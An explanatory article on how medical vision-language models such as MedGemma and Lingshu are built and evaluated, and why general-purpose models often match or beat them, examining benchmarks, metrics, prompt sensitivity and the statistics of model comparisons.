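# Why general-purpose vision-language models can outperform medical ones, and what this means for trust in clinical AI

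## What are general-purpose and medical vision-language models?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and relates them, usually by answering in text. General-purpose VLMs learn from broad data, some of which may be medical. Medical VLMs have had substantial further training on biomedical images and text, and most started as general-purpose models.

Further training on medical data does not always help. A medical VLM can score lower on medical questions than the general-purpose model its developers started from, and the two often tie. In *OmniMedVQA*, Hu, Li and colleagues tested eight general-purpose and four medical VLMs on a large collection of medical images. They were surprised to find that the medical models did worse overall, though they did better on some kinds of image, such as CT, MRI and X-ray.

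### From X-ray to answer

A user might give MedGemma 4B a chest X-ray and ask, "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). MedGemma 4B is a medical VLM with about four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google released it in 2025 and built it on its general-purpose Gemma 3 4B. The two models have the same architecture and differ only in the values of their parameters, so the steps below apply to both.

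Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding patches. Gemma's encoder, SigLIP, is a network of about 400 million parameters. Processing all 4,096 vectors would take the language model too much computation, so Gemma averages neighbouring vectors until a 16 by 16 grid remains, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each of the 256 remaining vectors covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) warns that small objects in large images may disappear at this fixed resolution. For many medical tasks the loss of detail seems tolerable, since Google Research and Google DeepMind found in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) that even 448 by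 448 pixels worked reasonably well.

The connector then translates the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In Gemma 3, the connector is a single learned matrix W that turns each image vector v into h = Wv, which has 2,560 numbers in the 4B model. Some other VLMs use a small two-layer network instead. The language model works on tokens, which are normally words or pieces of words, and it treats the 256 image vectors as tokens too. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes an earlier Google model in which the image tokens come before the question.

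The language model passes this sequence through its layers, 34 of them in Gemma 3 4B according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), and computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | image tokens, question, answer so far)

The model picks a token, perhaps "Yes", adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of "Yes" depends on both the image and the wording of the question, and the architecture does not fix how much each contributes.

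A CT scan takes more preparation, because the encoder accepts only flat colour pictures. MedGemma 1.5, the next version, receives a scan as up to 85 slices of 256 tokens each, for a maximum of 21,760 tokens, according to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). CT also records a wider range of densities than one colour channel can hold, so the red channel carries the whole range from air to bone, the green channel carries soft tissue, and the blue channel carries a narrow band in which fresh bleeding in the brain stands out. The new VLM Gemma 4 12B, one of the models in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), has no separate encoder and feeds image patches straight to the language model.

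### Models that only score a match

MedGemma is a generative VLM: it writes text. Contrastive VLMs write nothing. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder f for images and another, g, for text, and scores how well image x fits text t by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

score(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (|f(x)| |g(t)|)

Training raises the scores of matching image-caption pairs and lowers those of mismatched pairs. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025), a review, covers biomedical versions such as BioViL and BiomedCLIP. MedSigLIP is Google's medical version of SigLIP. To use it for the X-ray question, someone has to write a text for each possible answer, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", and see which scores higher. It can only rank those texts, so it cannot describe anything that nobody listed.

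The image half of a contrastive model often becomes the encoder of a generative one. MedSigLIP is the encoder inside MedGemma.

### How developers make a medical VLM

Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) described an early and influential recipe for medical VLMs in *LLaVA-Med*. They started from LLaVA, a general-purpose VLM, and took 600,000 captioned images from biomedical articles. In the first stage, the model learned to produce the captions while the encoder and the language model stayed frozen, so only the connector changed. The second stage was instruction tuning, or training on examples of requests with good replies. GPT-4 wrote these examples as conversations about 60,000 images, working from the captions and article text without seeing the images. The two stages took less than 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

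Averaged over three medical tests, LLaVA scored 35.2. The medical version scored between 13 and 15 after the caption stage and about 41 after instruction tuning. On the closed questions of one test, most of them yes-or-no, the caption-stage model got only 12.5 to 15.4% right. Failure to understand the images cannot explain that, because guessing would score near 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on a single instruction, to describe the image, made the model lose its ability to follow others. A medical model can therefore score poorly on a medical test for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

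Current recipes use more data and more training stages. For MedGemma, Google first retrained the image encoder on over 33 million medical image-text pairs, all but about 635,000 of which showed small patches of tissue under a microscope. It then continued the language model's pretraining, with medical images and their texts mixed in at a weight of 10%. Next, it used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each token, here on medical questions. Finally, it used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Google kept general data in the mix to protect the model's other abilities, and mostly succeeded. On MMMU, a general test of questions with images, MedGemma 4B scored 47.3 and its base model 48.8.

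In *Lingshu*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) used a similar process, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the encoder and connector on short captions, then the whole model on longer ones, and finished with instruction tuning. Adding RL on 100,000 examples did not change the average score, though the model gained 0.7 points on the medical part of MMMU and lost 1.6 on OmniMedVQA. They guess that RL improved the model's verbal reasoning but did not change its perception of the image. This does not conflict with the better generalisation Google reported from RL, because Google compared RL with supervised training on the same kind of material, while Xu and colleagues compared it with stopping before the RL stage.

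Studies disagree on whether the encoder itself should be medical. In LLaVA-Med, replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP raised the average score after fine-tuning from 73.9 to 75.4. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *MEDGPT-OSS*. In their preliminary trial, which used a much larger language model, plain CLIP beat BiomedCLIP, SigLIP and MedSigLIP.

Developers repeat this work as new base models appear. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the latest version of Google's MedGemma on 3 December 2026. It builds on Gemma 4, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2*, 2026).

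### Three meanings of "domain-specific"

People group medical VLMs such as MedGemma with two quite different kinds of system. One is the single-task model, trained for a job such as finding fractures on wrist X-rays. It cannot hold a conversation and usually accepts only one type of image. Zhang and colleagues point out that most biomedical AI systems in use are of this sort. The other is the clinical product, which combines a language model with instructions, databases, software and human checks. In Tanzania, for example, Jacaranda Health has fine-tuned an earlier version of MedGemma for maternity care. 自由時報 describes a service in which women text their symptoms in a local language and receive advice that nursing staff have approved.

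A result about one of these does not carry over to the others. Google tested MedGemma 4B on CRC100k, a set of tissue images to sort into types. The model scored 32.8 out of 100 as released and 94.5 after training on that one task, close to the 97.3 published for Virchow, a model made for pathology images. The first score is a very poor guide to what AI can do in pathology, and the second does not describe the model that Google distributes. Similarly, if a general-purpose VLM beats MedGemma at answering questions, that does not show that it would beat a fracture detector, and a bare model's score does not show how well the nurses in a text-message service catch its mistakes. Google itself distinguishes the model from a finished product. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* states that the model is not meant for deployment without clinical fine-tuning, and the licence, according to The Decoder's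 *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*, requires approval as a medical device before anyone uses the model directly for diagnosis or treatment.

### The common tests

Most comparisons rely on visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about an image. It answers closed questions with yes or no or by choosing from a list, and open questions in its own words.

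| Test | Images | Questions | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 315 | 3,515 | Radiology images of head, chest and abdomen; clinicians wrote the questions |
| SLAKE | 642 | 14,028 in English and Chinese | CT, MRI and X-ray images; physicians annotated them |
| PathVQA | 4,998 | 32,799 | Pathology images |
| OmniMedVQA | 118,010 | 127,995 | Images of 12 types from 73 existing classification datasets |

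VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA are the older benchmarks with known weaknesses. VQA-RAD's usual test set has only 451 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Li and colleagues count 315 images in VQA-RAD, with 313 in the training set and 203 in the test set, so at least 201 appear in both, though with different questions. Google's team split the data itself to avoid this overlap. It also dropped PathVQA from MedGemma's training because of possible data quality problems.

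OmniMedVQA is far larger, but its questions are simple. Hu and colleagues took datasets of images already labeled with, for example, a disease. They wrote question templates to fit the labels, then used GPT-3.5 to rephrase the questions and write wrong answer options. Nearly a third of the questions are only about the type of image or the body part it shows.

Two harder test sets use exam-style questions. MMMU covers many academic subjects, and medical comparisons use its health and medicine section. MedXpertQA has 2,000 expert-level questions with images, and scores on it vary widely. In Google's 2025 tests, MedGemma 4B answered 24.4% correctly and OpenAI's o3 answered 67.5% correctly.

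### Measures and test settings

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It suits closed questions, but it can mislead when a disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but useless, because it misses every case. Medicine therefore uses sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. This model has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. A model that finds 40 of the 50 cases and raises 95 false alarms has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but an accuracy of only 89.5%.

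F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is 0.43 for the model with the false alarms, most of whose alerts are wrong, and 0 for the one that always answers "no". When Google fine-tuned MedGemma to detect collapsed lungs, accuracy rose only from 85.9 to 87.8, while F1 rose from 59.7 to 71.5.

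Answers to open questions are scored by comparing the model's free text with a reference answer. Li and colleagues used recall, the share of reference words that appear in the model's answer, which never penalises extra words. Google used word-level F1, which does penalise them. If the reference is "left lower lobe" and the model writes "the left lower lobe of the lung", recall is 1 and F1 is 0.6. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the answer agreed with the reference, and human annotators reached the same verdict on 98 of the 100 responses checked.

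The choice of metric and data split can reverse a ranking. On VQA-RAD, Google's team measured a word-level F1 of 49.9 for MedGemma 4B and 53.6 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy instead, did not use Google's split, and found that MedGemma scored higher, 72.5 to 68.5.

The test conditions matter as much as the measure. In a zero-shot test the prompt contains no worked examples, and in a few-shot test it contains a handful. Neither changes the model's parameters. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the output vectors of the unchanged image encoder, to measure how much usable information those vectors hold. For grading diabetic eye disease, a linear probe raised MedSigLIP's AUC from 0.759 to 0.857. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.) Fine-tuning changes the model's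 own parameters by training it on examples of the task, and it can have a large effect. LLaVA-Med's average score rose from 41.2 zero-shot to 73.9 after fine-tuning on the training portions of the three older benchmarks.

"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, not the model's training. MedGemma's training data included the training portions of both SLAKE and VQA-RAD, so its zero-shot scores on those tests come from a model already trained on the same kind of question.

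## Does medical training improve a model over the one it started from?

Medical training sometimes improves a model, but not reliably. In tests of two medical VLMs from 2023, it made no measurable difference in most comparisons. Newer medical VLMs clearly beat their base models on some tests and lose to them on others. The wording of the questions also affects how large the difference is, and sometimes which model scores higher.

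The cleanest way to measure the effect of medical training is to give a medical model and its base model the same test. The models in such a matched pair have the same architecture and number of parameters, and differ only in medical training. But if MedGemma 4B and OpenAI's o3 get different scores, the cause could be medical training, size, architecture or anything else that Google and OpenAI do differently.

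Even comparing a medical model with its own base model does not isolate the effect of medical knowledge, because medical training usually teaches other things too. It may teach the model to follow instructions or to answer in the format a test requires. If the base model never had that training, the medical model can score higher without having more medical knowledge.

### Two early pairs on eight tests

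*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models and two medical VLMs with their base models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study with three more language models, questions about clinical notes, and fine-tuning. It found that developers had compared only six of the nine families of medical models in the extended study with their base models, and that no developer had tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

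The two VLMs were LLaVA-Med, which started from the first version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo, which started from OpenFlamingo and was trained further on medical textbooks and biomedical articles. Jeong and colleagues used only closed questions, from eight tests: VQA-RAD (272 questions), SLAKE (415), PathVQA (3,391) and five medical subjects from MMMU (25 each). They removed duplicate questions from VQA-RAD, along with training examples that reappeared in the test.

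They also searched for the best prompt for each model separately. For every test they tried 11 formats, which differed in details such as capitalization, punctuation and option labels. In the few-shot setting they combined each format with 10 different sets of three worked examples, for a total of 110 prompts. They then ran the real test with the prompt that had scored highest on a separate set of validation questions.

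To compare the two models in a pair, they calculated the relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = E[1(f_med(x) = y) − 1(f_gen(x) = y)]

Here x is a question with its image, y is the right answer, and f_med(x) and f_gen(x) are the answers of the medical model and the base model it started from. The function 1(...) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over the test questions. If the medical model gets 15 of 25 questions right and the base model gets 13, the relative accuracy is 2/25, or 0.08.

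A lead of two questions could easily be luck, so Jeong and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. They drew 25 questions at random from the 25 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some came up more than once and others not at all. They calculated the relative accuracy on this set and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed a confidence interval. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if it was all below zero, and tied otherwise.

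| Setting | Comparisons | Medical VLM won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 16 | 6.3% (1) | 75.0% (12) | 18.8% (3) |
| Three worked examples | 16 | 6.3% (1) | 81.3% (13) | 12.5% (2) |
| After fine-tuning | 6 | 16.7% (1) | 66.7% (4) | 16.7% (1) |

LLaVA-Med had the only zero-shot win and two of the three losses. One win in 16 is close to what chance alone would produce. With 95% intervals, about one comparison in 20 is a win or a loss even when the models are equally good, and Jeong and colleagues did not correct for making many comparisons.

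### How one win became ten

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the zero-shot analysis with two common shortcuts. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model and used it for both models, and they counted any lead as a win, even when the models were statistically tied. The medical VLMs' wins rose from 1 of 16 comparisons (6.3%) to 10 of 16 (62.5%).

Either shortcut can change the conclusion by itself. With three worked examples and a separate prompt for each model, LLaVA-Med won one of its eight comparisons. When the researchers compared only raw accuracy, it won five. The effect of the prompt was most striking for Clinical Camel, a medical language model with 70 billion parameters. When each model's prompt was chosen separately, Clinical Camel won none of its comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 36.4%. When both models used the prompt that worked best for Clinical Camel, it won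 54.5% and lost none. On one of these tests, the two models' best prompts had the same instruction and differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

A 62.5% win rate, or ten wins in 16 comparisons, would be weak evidence even if the prompts had been fair. If the models were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss with no ties, the medical models would still win ten or more about 23% of the time.

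### What a tie on 25 questions can show

The many ties do not prove that the models are equally good either. Ten of the 16 comparisons used an MMMU subject with only 25 questions. For a model that gets 60% of them right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percentage points either way. On PathVQA, with 3,391 questions, the same calculation gives less than two points.

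The bootstrap compares both models on the same questions, so the result depends on the questions that only one model answers correctly. Suppose there are 10 of these among the 25 questions. By the usual approximation, the medical model would have to get at least eight of the 10 right for the difference to count as a win, which would put it ahead by six questions, or 24 percentage points. A real improvement of 10 points would matter a great deal in practice, but it would usually count as a tie.

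The prompt search was also weak on these subjects, since each had only five validation questions. Several prompts could easily tie, and the top-scoring one could be chosen by luck. Combining the five subjects into one test of 125 questions would have cut the margin of error to about nine points. On the raw scores, LLaVA-Med generally did worse than LLaVA on MMMU, while Med-Flamingo generally did better than OpenFlamingo.

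The results on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA are better evidence that the medical models and the models they started from perform equally well, because these tests are larger and the scores within each pair were close. However, Jeong and colleagues tested only two pairs of VLMs, both old by the standards of the field.

### Fine-tuning and text-only models

Medical training might still be useful if it gave developers a better starting point for fine-tuning. To find out, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions of VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. They left out MMMU, which had only five training questions per subject. Med-Flamingo beat OpenFlamingo by 3.5 points on PathVQA, LLaVA-Med did worse than LLaVA on one test, and the other four comparisons were ties. To save computation, the researchers updated only some of the parameters or small added modules, and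 they warn that full fine-tuning could give different results.

Their study of ten medical language models, which take no images, covers many more comparisons and gives a more mixed picture.

| Questions | Setting | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Zero-shot | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
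| Clinical notes | Zero-shot | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Medical training did help with knowledge questions after both models in a pair were fine-tuned. The medical models never lost to the models they started from, but their average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, which are closer to the material a hospital would use, the two models performed almost the same after fine-tuning.

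Clinical Camel won 87.5% of its zero-shot comparisons on clinical notes and Med42-v1 won 75%, and neither lost any. Both started from Llama-2-70B, which had no instruction tuning, and were trained partly on conversations, so they may simply have been better at giving a usable answer. Worked examples reduce this advantage by showing the base model what an answer should look like. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel won none of its three comparisons and lost two. Med42-v1 still won two of three, so answer format may not explain its whole advantage.

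The choice of base model may also explain part of a much larger gap. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 347 case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The medical OpenBioLLM-8B got 30.0% right (confidence interval 25 to 35%), while Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 64.3% (59 to 69%). But Jeong and colleagues list the plain Llama-3-8B as the base of OpenBioLLM-8B, and that base lacked the extra general training Meta gave the Instruct version. The larger OpenBioLLM-70B did start from an Instruct model, and there the scores were almost equal, at 74.1% and 74.6%. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less when developers fine-tune them, but the difference in starting points could be part of the reason. It cannot explain the whole gap, because OpenBioLLM-8B also lost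 more than half of its zero-shot knowledge comparisons against the plain Llama-3-8B.

### Newer pairs

Newer medical VLMs have done better against their base models. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Lingshu and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, at two sizes in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* One of their seven tests, PMC-VQA, uses figures from biomedical articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

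| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 23.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| OmniMedVQA | 60.7 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 76.6 |
| PMC-VQA | 44.2 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| PathVQA | 62.1 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 76.1 |
| MMMU, medical part | 53.8 | 63.9 | 70.8 | 63.5 |
| SLAKE | 60.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 77.2 |
| VQA-RAD | 62.6 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 63.0 |

Lingshu-7B beat its base model on all seven tests, including by almost 20 points on SLAKE. Lingshu-32B beat its base model on five and scored lower on two. Its gains of more than 10 points on OmniMedVQA and PathVQA are too large to attribute to chance on tests of that size, but its lead on PMC-VQA is negligible. On MMMU and VQA-RAD, it scored about seven points below its base model and slightly below the much smaller Lingshu-7B.

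The two losses are less certain than they look. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but one can estimate the number of questions from the scores. Lingshu-32B's scores match 92 right answers out of 145 on MMMU and 158 out of 251 on VQA-RAD. With so few questions, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 11 points on MMMU and eight on VQA-RAD, assuming the two scores are independent. A question-by-question comparison could be more precise. There may also be an error in the scoring. Most of the other models' scores fit the same totals of 145 and 251, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B's scores don't match any whole number of right answers out of those totals. Liu and colleagues may have scored it on a different number of questions, for example by leaving out answers that their software could not read.

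Of the ten models in the study, a medical model scored highest on five of the seven tests, and general-purpose models led only on MMMU and VQA-RAD. The study's abstract emphasises that large general-purpose models match or surpass medical ones on several tests, which is also true.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the questions into "understanding" and "reasoning", using a classifier they trained on labelled questions from MedXpertQA. They write that most models did better on understanding, but in 66 of 70 cases their tables show higher scores for reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for instance, scores 71.7% on reasoning and 59.9% on understanding in MMMU. Some overall scores are also higher than both category scores, which is impossible if every question belongs to one category or the other. Lingshu-32B scores 31.1% on MedXpertQA overall, but 30.0% on reasoning and 27.5% on understanding. Until someone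 corrects the tables, this part of the study cannot show which skill medical training improves.

Google's own comparison, in the *MedGemma Technical Report*, is more favourable to medical training. On multiple-choice questions about tissue samples, MedGemma 4B got 69.8% right and its base model, Gemma 3 4B, got 37.1%. On grading diabetic eye disease, the scores were 64.9% and 14.4%. These tests came from private collections, and Google had trained MedGemma on large numbers of similar images. But MedGemma also did better on chest X-rays from two public datasets that Google had not used in training. Its F1 was 48.1 on CheXpert and 50.1 on ChestX-ray14, compared with 32.6 and 32.0 for Gemma.

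The advantage nearly disappeared on MedXpertQA's exam-style image questions, where MedGemma scored 24.4% and Gemma 22.3%. With 2,000 questions, a two-point gap is within the margin of error. *MMBU* (2026), a benchmark that included six pairs of medical and general-purpose models, also found that the benefit varied by field and by pair.

### The same pair with different wording

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B against MedGemma 4B, and LLaVA against LLaVA-Med, to see how much the wording of a question matters. The models had to detect brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, skin cancer, and breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 100 images, half with the disease. The researchers asked about every image in six ways, with and without the instruction to answer in one word.

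For pneumonia, the wording could decide which model won:

| Question | Gemma: right | Gemma: refused | MedGemma: right | MedGemma: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", in one word | 56% | 6% | 56% | 0% |
| The same options in reverse order, in one word | 52% | 1% | 75% | 0% |
| Does the image contain pneumonia? In one word | 15% | 84% | 72% | 1% |
| Does the image contain pneumonia? Free answer | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

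A researcher who used only the first wording would report a tie between MedGemma and Gemma. With the third, MedGemma would lead by 57 points, and with the fourth it would trail by 50 because it refused to answer at all. These differences in refusals have little to do with how well the models read X-rays. Averaged over the wordings, MedGemma gave more right answers than Gemma on all four tasks when it had to answer in one word, but fewer on three of the four without that restriction.

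McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical training gives no consistent advantage. In one of their examples, the breast cancer task, Gemma had an F1 of 51 and MedGemma 38. But MedGemma gave more right answers in the same one-word setting, 51% against 41%. F1 doesn't count healthy patients who are correctly cleared, so on a test where half the patients are sick, a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 67 while being right only half the time. Neither model could really do this task, and LLaVA-Med did no better on pneumonia, where it was right exactly 50% of the time with all six one-word questions.

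Developers see the same problem. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* notes that changing the prompts sometimes had a significant effect on scores, and that Google updated its prompts for the new model. Jeong and colleagues partly solved this by searching for a separate prompt for each model. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures each model at its best. Doctors will not try 11 prompt formats before asking a question, so they may get worse results.

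### Gains and failures that averages hide

Medical training can also greatly change a model's accuracy on one diagnosis with little effect on its average accuracy. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two medical models built on it, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The models answered 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Overall accuracy was 51.8% for Qwen, 53.4% for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 62.0% for Lingshu.

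The difference was much greater on collapsed lungs. Lingshu found 67% of the 432 cases, while Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision found none. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are medical models with the same base, so knowing that a model had medical training isn't enough to predict whether it can make a particular diagnosis.

Qwen found no cases with any of four prompts, so wording does not explain its failure. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, Lingshu found 86% of the cases and raised false alarms on 25% of the healthy images, so it was not just answering "yes" to everything. Kale and Bajwa then trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of the models that had failed. The classifier could detect collapsed lungs even though the models always answered "no", so some of the relevant information was inside the models but did not reach their answers.

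### Does medical training improve the image features?

Medical training could improve a VLM by helping its encoder capture more of the relevant detail, or by helping its language model make better use of the detail already captured. Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, tested only the encoders. They used linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on an encoder's vectors, to measure how well those vectors separate different diagnoses in eight medical datasets. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent for two pairs of models.

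| Images | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med | SigLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 92 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Chest CT | 93 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Chest X-ray | 96 | 96 | 95 | 98 |
| Breast ultrasound | 78 | 82 | 78 | 82 |
| Breast tissue | 86 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Cervical cells | 56 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| Retina | 57 | 57 | 53 | 66 |
| Skin | 74 | 73 | 76 | 77 |

Takeda and Sakai conclude that it is unclear whether training an encoder on medical images helps, and that a better text encoder often matters more. The first conclusion fits the LLaVA results, where LLaVA-Med scored higher than LLaVA on three datasets, lower on two and the same on three. They base the second largely on LLM2CLIP, a general-purpose model that uses a language model as its text encoder and did as well as some specialised medical models.

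The SigLIP pair suggests otherwise. MedSigLIP scored higher than SigLIP on all eight datasets and matched or beat LLM2CLIP on all eight. Some of the gains are too small to mean much on their own. The breast ultrasound test, for example, had only about 156 images, so its margin of error is about six points. But eight gains out of eight would be very unlikely if medical training had no effect. The largest gain, 13 points, was on retinal images, and Google had trained MedSigLIP on almost 200,000 of those. Google had also retrained the encoder, whereas the first stage of LLaVA-Med's training changed only the connector.

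Vectors that are easier to separate do not always contain more information about the disease. Some of the breast ultrasound images had words such as "Breast" or "Axilla" (armpit) printed on them, and Takeda and Sakai found that a classifier was using the printed text to make its decisions. The encoders of medical and general-purpose models were equally sensitive to these words.

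## How do medical models compare with the strongest general-purpose models?

The strongest general-purpose models beat medical VLMs on most tasks in MMBU, the broadest image benchmark that has tested both. But one medical model with four billion parameters nearly matched the best general-purpose model on one task, and smaller image studies have given mixed results. For text-only products, two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors get better answers from a clinical tool or a general-purpose model.

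A hospital choosing between MedGemma 4B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mainly wants to know which gives better answers, and it can find out by testing both on the same questions. That test can't show whether medical training helped MedGemma, because the models differ in more than their medical training. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, has not published its size or training data, and almost certainly used far more computing power than Google used for MedGemma.

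### How MMBU tests a model

A team led from Stanford University released *MMBU* in June 2026 and has since added newer models. It combines 410 existing datasets, of which 250 have labelled images, 84 have outlines around structures in the images, and 76 have boxes around objects. The images fall into 11 broad types and 35 narrower ones, such as specular microscopy and near-infrared imaging. They include electron microscopy and specimens from non-human species, so a high score would partly reflect skill in biology rather than patient care.

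The team left out datasets that developers often use to train medical VLMs, because a model might have already learned the answers. It also rejected any dataset with labels generated by a language model. But the sources are publicly accessible, so some models may still have been trained on some of the images.

MMBU has four tasks, each with a closed and an open version. In whole-image classification, the model identifies what an image shows. In two other tasks, it answers questions about the contents of a region marked by either a box or an outline. In object detection, it has to find an object and give the coordinates of a box around it, or, in the closed version, choose from a list of boxes.

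For closed questions, a program looks for the chosen option in the model's reply and counts the reply as wrong if it can't find one. For open classification questions, another language model, Qwen3-32B, decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Open detection uses the overlap between the model's box A and the correct box B:

IoU = area shared by A and B / total area covered by A and B

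The model's box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the reference box (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) is at least 0.5. A box that is exactly the right size but too far to one side by a third of its width just passes.

### Scores in the main comparison

The main comparison covers 21 models and uses micro-averaged F1, which pools all the answers before calculating F1. When each question has one right answer and the model always gives one answer, this is the same as accuracy. The table shows some of the results.

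| Model | Type | Whole image, closed | Whole image, open | Boxed region, closed | Outlined region, closed | Detection, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | General-purpose | 0.478 | 0.128 | 0.325 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General-purpose | 0.398 | 0.067 | 0.287 | 0.351 | 0.100 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | General-purpose | 0.381 | 0.110 | 0.239 | 0.313 | 0.061 |
| OctoMed-7B | Medical | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.210 | 0.258 | 0.033 |
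| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 0.333 | 0.061 | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.067 |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 0.317 | 0.041 | 0.240 | 0.402 | 0.076 |
| Chance | | 0.199 | – | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.172 |

Claude Opus 5 scored highest on all four tasks in both formats. On closed questions about whole images, it scored 0.478, compared with 0.351 for OctoMed-7B, the best medical model on that task, and 0.317 for MedGemma 4B. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because InternVL3.5-8B, a general-purpose model with about eight billion parameters, also beat every medical model on these questions, including the much larger Lingshu-32B.

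The gap almost disappeared on closed questions about outlined regions, where the models chose from given answers. MedGemma 4B, a small model, scored 0.402, with a margin of error of 0.017, and Opus 5 scored 0.418, with a margin of 0.011. When the models had to name the contents of the region in their own words, Opus 5 scored twice as high as MedGemma, 0.086 compared with 0.043.

No model did well overall. Even Opus 5 got less than half of the closed whole-image questions right. In closed detection, it was the only model that did better than choosing boxes at random, and all the medical models did worse.

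Some models scored below chance, as the caption-stage version of LLaVA-Med did. On closed whole-image questions, LLaVA-Med scored 0.157 and Lingshu-7B scored 0.150. Poor image reading alone can't explain scores this low. The scoring program probably could not find a valid choice in many of their replies.

### Newer models under different conditions

*MMBU* also evaluates eight general-purpose models in a "full-context" test of about 25,000 questions. Each question describes the specimen, the type of image and details such as the stain, and the prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step. The score is the average accuracy over the eight combinations of task and format. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 0.453, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 0.425 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 0.404. Qwen3.8-27B, the only model in this evaluation with downloadable weights, scored 0.272.

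The full-context evaluation did not include any medical VLMs, and it would be a mistake to use their scores from the main comparison instead. Opus 5 was in both evaluations. Its score on closed detection rose from 0.203 in the main comparison to 0.488 with full context, while its score on closed whole-image questions rose only from 0.478 to 0.533. The prompts, the questions and the measure all changed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, or how much MedGemma would have gained from the same changes.

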